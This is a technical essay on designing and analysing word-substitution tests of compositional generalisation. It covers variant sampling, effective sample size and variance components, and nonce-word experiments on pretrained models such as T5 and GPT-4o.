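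Some strata may also be nearly empty. A few of BLiMP's constructions accept only certain verbs and adjectives, and White and Arase couldn't find enough rare ones. They filled the gaps with words of the nearest available frequency and treated the results for those constructions as descriptive only. In the original BLiMP, which wasn't planned around word frequency, the 20 most frequent content words fill 14% of the places where White and Arase controlled it, compared with less than 5% in each of their frequency bands.

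### Five variants out of 1,895

In the course-advice data, ADV, much can depend on one line of the sampling plan, because the four kinds of variant come from lists of 424 topics, 492 instructors, 1,720 departments and 1,895 course numbers. In the main text of *From SCAN to Real Data* (2021), an earlier version of their study, Shi and colleagues write that they sampled five variants for each primitive. In the appendix, they write that they sampled five for each source sentence, to cover all the variants.

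If the main text is right, the whole test rests on 20 variants, which is 0.4% of the 4,531 on the lists. Five course numbers have to represent 1,895, and a single awkward one would account for a fifth of the results in its category. If the appendix is right, each sentence gets a fresh draw and coverage builds up. After 100 sentences with a slot for a topic, the expected coverage is

1 − (1 − 5/424)¹⁰⁰ = 69%

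of the topics. For course numbers the same calculation gives 23%. Covering all 1,895 of them would take at least 379 sentences, even if no number were ever drawn twice.

The size of the training set supports the appendix's account. Every variant in the test needs one exposure example, and the standard training set has 6,038 items. With 20 variants, the other 6,018 items would have to be ordinary questions, but the Advising collection has only 4,570. With all 4,531 variants, the training set would need only 1,507 ordinary questions, which the collection can supply. For GEO, the same calculation gives 723 items (618 ordinary questions plus 105 variants), one fewer than the published figure of 724.

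Five versions of every question in Advising would make 22,850 items, but the test set has 107,614. Shi and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps they used many combinations of variants in questions with several slots.

If the appendix reading is correct, exposure examples make up 75% of the ADV training set, compared with 15% for GEO and 0.2% for SCAN. Most of the ADV training examples would then have been the same four questions with thousands of different fillers. This may partly explain why all three networks did so much worse on the variants in ADV than on their training data, a drop that Shi and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the questions.

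### How substitution changes the weights

Filling every slot with every variant produces more test items from templates with more slots or longer lists of fillers, so those templates count for more in the average.

Shi and colleagues report only the total for SCAN, 308,240 test commands, but the breakdown can be reconstructed from the grammar. Suppose that they replaced one verb at a time with its ten variants, changing both occurrences if a command contains the same verb twice. "Jump and walk" then yields 20 items, ten with a variant of "jump" and ten with a variant of "walk", while "jump and turn left" yields only ten:

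| Verbs in the command | Original commands | Share of SCAN | Test items | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verb, single clause | 84 | 0.4% | 840 | 0.3% |
| One verb and "turn" | 6,048 | 28.9% | 60,480 | 19.6% |
| The same verb twice | 3,528 | 16.9% | 35,280 | 11.4% |
| Two different verbs | 10,584 | 50.6% | 211,680 | 68.7% |
| Only "turn" | 666 | 3.2% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 20,910 | 100% | 308,280 | 100% |

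Subtracting the 40 commands used for exposure leaves 308,240, the published number, so the reconstruction is very likely right. Commands with two different verbs make up 51% of SCAN but 69% of the test.

The remedy is to average in two steps. The tester treats each original command as one template, averages over all the items made from it, and then averages over the templates. Commands with two different verbs then have a weight of 52%, their share of the commands that contain any of the four verbs. If a network got 90% of those commands and 100% of the others right, the simple average would be 93.1% and the two-step average 94.8%. The difference hardly matters when scores are as high as those on SCAN.

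It could matter more on GEO, where a question about a state produces 49 items and a question about a capital only 8. If the four kinds of question were equally common and every question had one slot, those about states and cities would make up 84% of the test. White and Arase avoid this problem by averaging within each construction before averaging across constructions.

A stricter approach gives credit for a question only if the model gets every version of it right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that scores drop well below ordinary accuracy when only consistently correct answers count. These scores depend on the number of versions, so two of them are comparable only if that number is the same. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each version right would get full credit for 77% of questions with five versions and 60% of questions with ten.

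### False, odd and ambiguous sentences

Some fillers in the right category still spoil the item, most often by making the sentence false. This doesn't matter when the task is to translate a question into a database query, but it reverses the answer to a yes-or-no question. Wold and colleagues therefore look up the answer again after each substitution. For every template, they draw one pair of names for which the answer is yes and another pair of the same types for which it is no, so a model can't do better than chance by learning that questions of a certain form usually have the answer "yes".

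Odd sentences are less of a problem, as long as the rule still determines the answer. Newman and colleagues accepted verbs that make little sense in their templates, since even a nonsensical verb has to agree with its subject. A wrong answer on such a sentence is evidence against the model having learned a rule for all verbs, although the error may never matter in practice. It helps to mark odd items in advance and report them separately.

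Test designers should leave out ambiguous sentences, because they have no single right answer. For instance, "experiences" is the correct verb form after "The officer", but a model that reads from left to right might expect a noun instead, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". Newman and colleagues mention this as a possible source of error for GPT-2, one of their models. Place names can also be ambiguous. "Mississippi" is both a state and a river, and in GEO only the word after it, spelled "rivier", shows which one is meant.

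### Near-duplicates

Removing test items that also occur in training is not enough if the training data contain almost the same sentence with another variant. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues pooled the original SCAN commands with all the filled ones and put a random 80% into training. A test command such as "jump_3 left" has ten close relatives with the same output, one with "jump" and nine with its other variants. On average, eight of the ten would be in the training data. High scores are therefore to be expected, and Shi and colleagues used this split only as a baseline for training with fewer examples.

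To avoid this, a tester can keep all versions of a sentence on the same side of the split, or withhold certain variants from every template. Which is better depends on whether the templates or the fillers are supposed to be new. Shi and colleagues deliberately keep the original sentence in training in their main experiments, because they are testing whether the network can transfer what it knows about that sentence to a new word. Accidental duplicates, however, can undermine the test. If "donut" is in the test as an unseen variant and "doughnut" is in the training data, a model that splits words into pieces may get the answer from the spelling.

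### Filters that keep the easy items

Large tests inevitably contain unsuitable variants, so many testers filter their items, and a language model is a cheap way to do it. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) show that filtering with a language model can bias the result. They used sentence pairs for which people had chosen the better sentence, with around 20 people judging the English pairs and around 12 the Quebec French pairs. They then had three language models judge the same pairs and compared the models' choices with the people's.

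The filter chosen in advance removed 426 of the 1,693 French pairs. Human judges had failed to support the intended answer in only 85 of these. The other 341 were good pairs, and the filter missed 27 bad ones. The good pairs it removed were also unusually hard. Across both languages, ten other language models scored 18.9 points lower on them than on the good pairs it kept. Removing all the pairs it flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random.

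One of the flagged French pairs is itself a substitution, and a tester would want to keep it. The two sentences differ only in whether cronyism on a television programme is called "copinages" or "plugs", a borrowing from English. The French word was the intended choice, and 92% of the human judges chose it, but only two of the ten tested models did. Six of the seven filters that Tang and Qu tried flagged the pair.

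Items that people disagree on also tend to be harder for models. Good pairs on which a single human judge disagreed with the intended answer were 13.7 points harder for the models than the rest, so any filter based on disagreement will make a test somewhat easier. But the gap was larger for all seven language-model filters. The filtering hardly affected the ranking of the tested models, so it does most harm when the absolute score matters, such as when testing whether a model has learned a rule. A tester can limit the damage by using a language model only to flag doubtful items, having several people decide which to remove, and publishing the score with and without the removed items.

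## How many variants, templates and items are needed

Once a tester has templates and variants, generating more test items takes almost no effort. Shi and colleagues tested their networks on 308,240 SCAN commands, but these cover only 40 variants. If a network hasn't learned to map "jump_3" to JUMP, it may get thousands of items wrong for this one reason, and the tester learns nothing new from them after the first few errors.

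If a network gets either all or none of the items right for each variant, one item per variant is enough, and a test with 40 variants provides only 40 independent observations. If accuracy doesn't depend on the variant, the test provides far more. Most tests fall somewhere in between.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision as a test set of related ones. For n items, with m items per variant, it is

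n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the results on two items that share a variant. It is 1 if a variant's items all succeed or fail together, and 0 if they have no more in common than any other items. Survey researchers call the denominator the design effect. They need it because a hundred people on one street tell them less about a country than a hundred people on different streets.

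On SCAN, each variant occurs in 7,706 items. If ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is

308,240 / (1 + 7,705 × 0.1) ≈ 400.

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 308,240 |
| 0.01 | 3,949 |
| 0.1 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 |

The effective size can't exceed the number of variants divided by ρ, here 40 / 0.1 = 400, however many templates the tester adds. With 100 templates per variant, the test would have 4,000 items and an effective size of 367, so the other 304,240 items add very little.

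The value of 0.1 is an assumption, because the published tables don't break scores down by variant. It may be too high for SCAN, where "jump_0" and "jump_7" are interchangeable labels. City names differ in length, frequency and spelling, so the correlation could well be higher on GEO.

Measured correlations in other tests vary widely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on several test sets. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score an unlimited test of the same kind would give. MGSM, one of these sets, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its standard error was 0.86 points when Miller treated all 2,500 items as independent, and 1.62 when he allowed for their grouping by problem. The 2,500 items therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones, which implies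 a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

The correct standard error is easy to calculate if every variant has the same number of items. It is roughly the standard deviation of the variants' average scores divided by the square root of the number of variants. Another method is to repeatedly draw whole groups of items at random and measure how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that have several paraphrases, resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

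### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists faced the same problem long before anyone tested language models. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and nearly all of them read the nouns faster. An analysis that accounts only for differences between people will give strong evidence that people read nouns faster than verbs. But the experimenter may have happened to choose easy nouns. If so, the difference would appear again with 50 new readers but disappear with 20 new nouns.

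In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Treating words as a fixed effect supports conclusions only about the words in the experiment. To draw a conclusion about words in general, the researcher has to treat those words as a sample too. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's critique profoundly changed how researchers analysed such studies.

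Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how often different analyses would report an effect that didn't exist. When an analysis treated only the people or only the words as a sample, its false-positive rate could in extreme cases be at least ten times the intended rate.

A substitution test has templates and variants in place of people and words. Grouping the items by variant corrects for the correlation between items that share a variant, but not between items that share a template, which also tend to succeed or fail together.

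### Templates and variants as two samples

Let T be the number of templates and V the number of variants, with every variant in every template. The variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is then

σ²T/T + σ²V/V + σ²E/(TV).

Here σ²T measures how much templates differ in difficulty, σ²V does the same for variants, and σ²E covers everything particular to one combination of template and variant. Adding variants reduces the σ²V and σ²E terms but not the σ²T term.

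Suppose that the three variances are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.15. They add up to 0.21, which is the variance of single right-or-wrong results when a network gets 70% of items right. A test of about 1,000 items can have quite different standard errors:

| Templates × variants | Template term | Variant term | Remaining term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 0.00400 | 0.00020 | 0.00015 | 6.6 points |
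| 100 × 10 | 0.00040 | 0.00200 | 0.00015 | 5.0 points |
| 32 × 32 | 0.00125 | 0.00063 | 0.00015 | 4.5 points |

The naive calculation gives 1.4 points for all three. For a fixed number of items, the best ratio of templates to variants is σ²T to σ²V, here two to one. But 45 templates with 22 variants reduce the standard error only to 4.4 points, so the exact ratio matters little as long as neither number is small. With five variants, the variant term alone contributes 6.3 points, and adding templates does not reduce it.

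To estimate an average, it is usually better to put each variant into only some of the templates than into all of them. If every template occurs equally often, and so does every variant, the last term becomes σ²E divided by the total number of items, and the other two terms stay the same. For example, a tester with 1,000 templates and 40 variants can put one variant into each template, so that every variant occurs 25 times. This takes 1,000 items instead of the 40,000 needed for full crossing, and has a standard error of 2.6 points. Full crossing is still useful for finding out which combinations fail.

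Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked calculations of this kind against real results. The data came from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that generates many versions of each template by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematical language model solve the problems, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems and recorded how much the scores varied. The last column shows how often an ordinary 95% interval, which treats the problems as independent, contained the score on the whole pool:

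| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Intervals containing the pool score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The intervals were about as wide in the last row as in the first, although the scores varied more than three times as much. The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74, so further variants added little. Going from 5 to 10 variants per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

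More data can make a faulty confidence interval worse. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows this in simulations of tests with many items but few prompt wordings. As the number of items grows, an interval that ignores the error from the choice of wordings shrinks, but that error does not, so the interval misses the true value more often. The same happens in a substitution test if the tester keeps adding templates for a handful of variants.

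### When the list is complete

The formula assumes that the templates and variants are samples from much larger populations, which isn't always true. GEO includes every listed city, river, state and capital, so a claim about only those names has no uncertainty from sampling variants, and the variant term drops out. The term is still needed for a claim about American place names in general.

*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST (February 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the given questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Each needs its own uncertainty interval. Two models can differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to say that they differ on similar questions. A tester who wants to know whether a model has learned a rule will usually need the interval for generalised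 accuracy.

A large sample from a short list lies between these cases. Sampling without replacement multiplies the variant term by the share of the list left out of the sample, so using 40 of the 80 variants on a list halves the term. In Qiu's experiment, the simple design-effect formula predicted that scores from 10 × 10 tests would vary 2.77 times as much as scores from 100 × 1 tests, but the measured ratio was 3.52. When Qiu made a similar correction for the limited supply of templates, the prediction rose to 3.49.

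### Training runs

For a network trained from scratch, the tester also samples training runs. If the question is how well a type of network generalises, each run is one observation, however many items are used to test it. With R runs, the variance has a further term, σ²R/R, where σ²R is the variance of the score between runs.

This term can be larger than all the others. On GEO, with one example of each variant in context, the recurrent network of Shi and colleagues scored 44.95% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.69 points over five runs. If the 21,350 test items were independent, the standard error would be

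√(0.4495 × 0.5505 / 21,350) = 0.0034,

or 0.34 points. The standard error over runs is 14.69/√5 = 6.6 points. For a 95% interval, the usual multiplier of 1.96 has to rise to 2.78, because five runs give only a rough idea of the standard deviation. The interval is therefore about ±18 points, from 27% to 63%, whereas the item-based calculation suggests ±0.7.

Even ±18 leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, since all five runs answered the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which includes differences between answers and between training seeds. Repeating the training shows only the prediction noise, so a network could get the same score in every run and still do much better or worse on other templates.

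The published averages and standard deviations are enough to check which differences in the study are larger than the variation between runs. The intervals below treat the runs as independent and use Welch's method, which allows the two sets of runs to have different spreads:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Clear of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEO: convolutional over recurrent | 24.5 | ±18 | yes |
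| GEO: convolutional over transformer | 23.5 | ±15 | yes |
| GEO: transformer over recurrent | 1.0 | ±20 | no |
| GEO, convolutional: standard over difficult setting | 18.3 | ±11 | yes |
| GEO, transformer: standard over challenging setting | 9.0 | ±16 | no |
| GEO, recurrent: example over dictionary rule | 31.3 | ±18 | yes |
| GEO, transformer: example over dictionary rule | 9.6 | ±17 | no |
| ADV, transformer: dictionary rule over example | 4.8 | ±5.4 | no |

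The convolutional network still leads on GEO, and some of the evidence that examples work better than rules remains. Across the three datasets and three types of network, four of the nine differences between examples and rules are distinguishable from zero, and all four favour examples. The transformer did better with rules on ADV, but this apparent exception may be due to chance.

The results support a general tendency for prior knowledge of the primitive to matter, but for most of the networks they don't show how large the effect is. Of the study's 27 comparisons between a standard setting and a harder one, only two show a difference clear of zero, both for the convolutional network on GEO. Yet the average score is lower in the harder setting in all 27. Eighteen of these compare the standard setting with the difficult one and don't share any runs. If the difficult setting made no difference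 and the runs were independent, the average score would fall in all 18 by chance only about once in 260,000 times.

More runs would have helped, though not quickly. With a standard deviation of 14.69, an interval of ±5 points takes about 36 runs.

### Comparing results on the same items

Some of this uncertainty cancels out when two networks answer the same items. If both find the same templates hard, an unlucky choice of templates lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. Miller recommends analysing the differences item by item and gives this formula for their standard error:

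SE² = SE²A + SE²B − 2r × SEA × SEB,

where r is the correlation between the two scores. If each score has a standard error of 4.5 points, the standard error of the difference is 6.4 points without any correlation and 4.5 with a correlation of 0.5.

Substitution tests can also compare how a single network handles "jump left twice" and "jump_0 left twice". Both commands use the same template, so the template's difficulty largely cancels out and the difference shows how much the swap lowers performance. Pairing the commands doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of variants, because it can't show how the network would have handled another variant, such as "jump_11".

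Averaging several answers per problem also helps if the model picks its words partly at random. In Wang's example, which uses the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 11 points when they are analysed separately and 8 when their results are paired. Pairing and averaging together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

To plan a comparison, a tester can use Miller's formula for the number of independent questions. If answers have no random variation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level requires

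n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω²/δ²,

where ω² is the variance of the differences between the two models on single questions. For a difference of 3 points, Miller uses ω² = 1/9 and gets 969 questions. The assumptions in the example (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) actually give ω² = 1/12, for which 727 questions would be enough. Either way, the formula counts independent questions. If the items come in groups, the variance has to include the correlation within each group, which can raise the number of items several times over.

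### Small samples and perfect scores

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that relying on this theorem is unsafe for test sets with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer. Resampling the same data did not solve the problem.

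The warning about small samples applies even to many substitution tests with a large number of items, because the number of variants matters more. If a network handles 18 of 20 variants, the conventional confidence interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent right-or-wrong results, runs from 70% to 97%. In their simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Qiu found a similar weakness in real data, where intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the pool score 93% of the time with 20 templates but only 85% with 10.

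The conventional method breaks down completely when the score is perfect, because the estimated standard error is then zero. Yet the sample may simply have missed the variants that the network fails on, which happens with probability (1 − q)ᴺ if they make up a share q of the list and the tester draws N at random. The largest q that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

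q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

| Variants without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

3/N is a good approximation for all but the smallest samples. N must be the number of variants, not items, because a network could get all 300 items made from 20 variants right and still fail on a tenth of untested variants. The calculation also requires a random sample of variants. Forty perfect scores on words like "jump_0" are weak evidence that the network can handle synonyms or misspellings.

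The same reasoning applies to training runs. If five runs out of five are perfect, up to 45% of all runs could still fail, so this result is weak evidence that a training method reliably produces networks that have learned the rule.

### Planning a test from a pilot

All these formulas need variances that the tester doesn't know in advance. Guessing them is risky because the main source of error differs from test to test. In a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between the AI judges that scored the answers accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, most of the variance came from the questions. A small pilot, in which every variant goes into every template, shows where the variation lies in the test at hand:

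1. Decide which templates, variants and training runs the conclusion should cover, and how precise it has to be. Suppose that the tester wants a standard error of 3 points for one trained network.

2. Draw the pilot at random from the same lists as the main test. In Qiu's experiments, pilots based on only six original questions could misjudge the effect of grouping by as much as 38%. With 15 or more, the error was usually below about 16%. A pilot of 20 templates and 15 variants has 300 items.

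3. Estimate the three variances. Averaging the results by template and by variant leaves σ²E as what the two averages can't explain. Suppose that this is 0.15, that the template averages have a variance of 0.05, and that the variant averages have a variance of 0.0275. Part of the variation between averages is just noise, so the tester subtracts it:

   σ²T = 0.05 − 0.15/15 = 0.04

   σ²V = 0.0275 − 0.15/20 = 0.02

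4. Compare possible designs. With every variant in every template, 94 templates and 47 variants are enough, but they produce 4,418 items. With 100 templates and 60 variants, and only 12 variants per template, the standard error is 2.9 points with 1,200 items.

5. If the conclusion concerns a type of network, train several pilot runs and add σ²R/R. Suppose that the runs have a standard deviation of 6 points. Ten runs then add 0.06²/10 = 0.00036 to the variance, and the standard error rises from 2.9 to 3.5 points. It is wise to plan for more runs than this suggests, because a standard deviation from five runs could easily be half the true value.

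6. If the analysis is too complicated for a formula, simulate it. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, took a reading experiment with 1,020 people and 420 words and repeatedly drew smaller experiments from it. With 40 people and 40 words, they would have detected the known effect only 41% of the time, and a published formula had been too optimistic about the numbers required. A tester can do the same with the pilot's templates and variants.

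7. Run the main test on fresh templates and variants, and calculate the standard error again from its results. The variances can change a good deal if the network scores much higher or lower than in the pilot.

When a tester divides items between a pilot and a main test, all variants of the same original question should go in the same part. Qiu first split GSM-Symbolic by template within each difficulty level, then noticed that templates at different levels came from the same original questions, so most of the questions in the pilot were also in the main test. Correcting the split did not change the predicted precision of the average score, but it reduced the apparent accuracy of the intervals for a more complicated measure.

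A pilot may use more model calls than it saves. Qiu's took 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for a single test of 100 problems, so it was worthwhile only if the results could help to plan several tests. Using earlier results on the same items instead takes fewer calls, provided that the models are similar. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu could predict the precision for a typical new system from the public results of three earlier ones. The prediction was less reliable for any particular system because the correlation within projects varied between systems.

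## Substitution tests on pretrained language models

COGS limits a network to one training sentence with "hedgehog", but the limit holds only if the network hasn't been trained on other text. Before researchers tried T5, a language model from Google, on COGS, it had been trained on about a trillion tokens of English web text, and people often write about feeding and rescuing hedgehogs. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and the shorter training on a particular task that comes after it is called fine-tuning.

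Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, used a 1958 experiment by Jean Berko to explain the problem. Berko told children about an invented creature, a wug, and asked what two of them would be called. A child who answers "wugs" must have a rule for plurals. If Berko had asked about slugs, the right answer would not have shown that the child had a rule, because the child might have remembered the word.

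On the generalisation test with the real words, the transformer that Kim and Linzen (2020) trained from scratch scored 35%, whereas T5 scored 83% with a training recipe from *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021). The gap could mean that pretraining makes a model more systematic, or just that T5 had already learned how to use words such as "hedgehog" from pretraining.

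### Replacing the held-out words

Kim and colleagues replaced every held-out word in COGS, both in the sentences and in the formulas. In one version they used random strings of letters, some pronounceable, like "bahufowu", and others not, like "dvalcxw". They searched T5's pretraining text to make sure that none of the strings occurred there, but T5 still splits each string into familiar pieces. In the other version, they added new tokens to T5's vocabulary, with embeddings that had not been pretrained.

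They also added a control that COGS lacks. After training on "The hedgehog ate the cake", a model might get "The girl saw the hedgehog" wrong because the position is new or because the word is rare. The control therefore tests the same words in positions where they have already occurred, as in "The hedgehog ate the donut". These are the results for the medium-sized T5:

| Held-out words | All generalisation cases | Lexical cases only | Same words, familiar position |
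|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Short pronounceable strings | 64% | 74% | 70% |
| Short random strings | 69% | 80% | 75% |
| New tokens, random starting values | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New tokens, average of existing embeddings | 6% | 7% | 38% |

Kim and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated T5's generalisation by 14 to 19 points, based on the results with the strings, or by about 51 points, based on the results with the new tokens.

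The control suggests that these two losses have different causes. With invented strings, T5 did no better in familiar positions than in new ones, so most of the loss seems to come from the difficulty of handling strange words at all. (T5 did slightly better in new positions, but this means little because the two sets contain different mixes of sentences.) With new tokens given random starting values, T5 got 79% right in familiar positions and only 37% in new ones. It could write these tokens, since about 97% of its answers on the lexical cases contained at least one, but it couldn't extend their use to new positions the way it had with "hedgehog".

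A fully systematic model would do equally well in every row, and T5 clearly didn't. But the new tokens are odd evidence about ordinary language use, where a model always receives an unfamiliar word as a string of familiar pieces. The outcome also depends heavily on the new tokens' starting values. Random values gave 32% and averaged values gave 6%, although T5 learned the exposure examples perfectly in both cases.

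In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues gave a small T5 different amounts of pretraining before testing it with new tokens:

| Tokens of pretraining | Generalisation | Gap between familiar and new positions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75% | 3 points |
| 1 million | 68% | 4 points |
| 5 million | 60% | 2 points |
| 25 million | 54% | 2 points |
| 50 million | 52% | 8 points |
| 100 million | 79% | 2 points |
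| 1 billion | 72% | 4 points |
| 1 trillion | 28% | 48 points |

They present this as a case of inverse scaling, in which more training makes a model worse. The evidence for a steady trend is thin. The correlation between amount of pretraining and score was only −0.29 (p = 0.07), and the model pretrained on 100 million tokens scored higher than the one with no pretraining. The model in the last row stands out, but it also differed from the others in its training text, which came from web pages instead of Wikipedia. The safer conclusion is that the released T5 handled untrained tokens much worse than the same network without pretraining.

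### The same result with other models and tasks

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the experiment with invented strings. They included BART, another pretrained model, along with networks trained from scratch, and extended the method to SCAN's "turn left" test and to the Geography questions:

| Test | Words | T5 | BART | Transformer from scratch | LSTM from scratch |
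|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, generalisation | original | 82.9% | 78.6% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| | pronounceable strings | 50.0% | 44.5% | 57.6% | 22.6% |
| | random strings | 48.0% | 33.5% | 56.6% | 22.3% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | original | 70.3% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| | pronounceable strings | 20.0% | 37.7% | 60.4% | 69.4% |
| | random strings | 17.7% | 23.9% | 61.9% | 59.0% |
| Geography, random split | original | 92.5% | 89.2% | 82.3% | 74.0% |
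| | pronounceable strings | 89.4% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 76.7% |
| | random strings | 88.8% | 79.9% | 82.7% | 77.1% |

On COGS, replacing words such as "hedgehog" with strings such as "bahufowu" barely changed the scores of the networks trained from scratch, since the two are equally new to them. Both pretrained models, T5 and BART, lost more than 30 points. This drop took them from well ahead of the transformer trained from scratch to behind it.

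T5 lost about twice as much here as in the earlier study. Kim and colleagues had trained it for five times as many steps on the strings as on the original words and had checked that it learned every exposure example, which may explain part of the difference. The pretrained models also lost between 3 and 9 points on the random split of Geography, which doesn't withhold any particular kind of example. This is another sign that strange words hurt performance even when there is no rule to extend.

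Exact-match scoring can be misleading for pretrained models too. T5 places spaces differently from the reference formulas, and it would have scored zero on COGS instead of 82.9% if Sun and colleagues had counted those differences as errors.

Familiarity with words cannot be the whole benefit of pretraining, however. T5 got 95% of SCAN's withheld "jump" commands right and BART got 0.4%, though BART's pretraining text must also have contained the word "jump" many times. Orhan found that models pretrained only on other languages, or only on program code, also did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. These models had presumably rarely seen English words such as "hedgehog", although code contains many English words. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the scores worse. So models seem to learn something more general from language or code, as well as the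 particular words.

One could reasonably object that the gap in the fine-tuning data is enough to make the test valid, because T5 never wrote COGS formulas in pretraining. Kim and colleagues reply that the test would then measure whether a model can adapt to a new format when some words are rare. Knowing that is useful to anyone who needs a program that turns sentences into formulas, but it doesn't settle whether a model that understands "X saw Y" can work out "Y saw X" without having seen evidence of it.

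Testers can also try to measure exposure instead of preventing it. Peng, Uselis and colleagues do this for CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026). On artificial data, where they controlled which pairings of objects and properties the models had seen, accuracy fell steadily as the tested pairings became less familiar. For real benchmarks, they estimated familiarity from the overlap with COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. The quality of that estimate depends on how well COCO represents the real training data.

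### Four ways to find something new

| Remedy | What it keeps out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce word | earlier sentences with the word | strange spellings are hard in themselves, and nobody outside the developer can search a secret training set |
| New token | any earlier training of its embedding | the tester needs access to the model's weights, and starting values affect the score |
| Invented world | earlier knowledge of its rules | the rules may clash with what the model has learned about the real world |
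| Facts later than the training data | earlier knowledge of those facts | the words are old, and the next model will have read the facts |

Nonce words have to be new to the model. "Dax" is no longer a good choice, because "dax twice" has appeared in published research since 2018 and the DAX is Germany's main share index. Recent facts also stop being new. A question about a company founded last month is new to today's models, unless they can search the web, but the tester has to write new questions for each generation of models.

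A deeper limitation is that a pretrained model may already know the rule being tested, even when the filler is new. "Twice" and "left" mean much the same in SCAN as in English, and *ORDER* (Sathi and Tiwari, 2026) gives this as the reason modern language models largely succeed on SCAN. A small network trained only on SCAN has to learn what "twice" does from the commands. A pretrained model that handles "bahufowu twice" may be applying a rule it learned from millions of sentences. That is still systematic generalisation to a new word, but it is little evidence of how much data the model needed to learn the rule.

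### Nonce directions in DecompSR

Most current models take instructions from a prompt, so a tester can put the exposure examples there and skip fine-tuning. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) does this with short stories about objects on a grid. Each sentence gives the position of one object relative to another, and the model has to give the relation between two of the objects as one of eight directions, such as "above" or "lower-left". The number of steps is the number of sentences the model has to combine.

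In the nonce version, invented words such as "voure" and "meanion" replace the directions in the story. These are the shares of correct answers for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and o4-mini from 2025:

| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonce | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
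| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Random guessing among eight directions would give about 0.13. Replacing only the objects' names with first names, city names or nonsense hardly changed the scores. McPheat and colleagues conclude that the models handle new names well but can't systematically use new words for directions.

That conclusion is fair only if the prompt contained enough information to work out what the words mean. It has no glossary. Instead, it gives five stories in nonce words, each followed by an equivalent story in English, with 25 pairs of sentences in all. There are eight nonce words, two for each basic direction:

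| Direction | Nonce words | Sentences in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| above | eliam, picited | 4 and 3 |
| below | meanion, absol | 6 and 4 |
| left | unclust, imach | 4 and 2 |
| right | writent, voure | 6 and 6 |

The meanings of some words have to be inferred by comparing phrases. "Imach" occurs only in "absol imach", which corresponds to "below and to the left". "Absol voure" corresponds to "below and to the right", and "voure" alone corresponds to "right". So "absol" means "below", and "imach" must mean "left".

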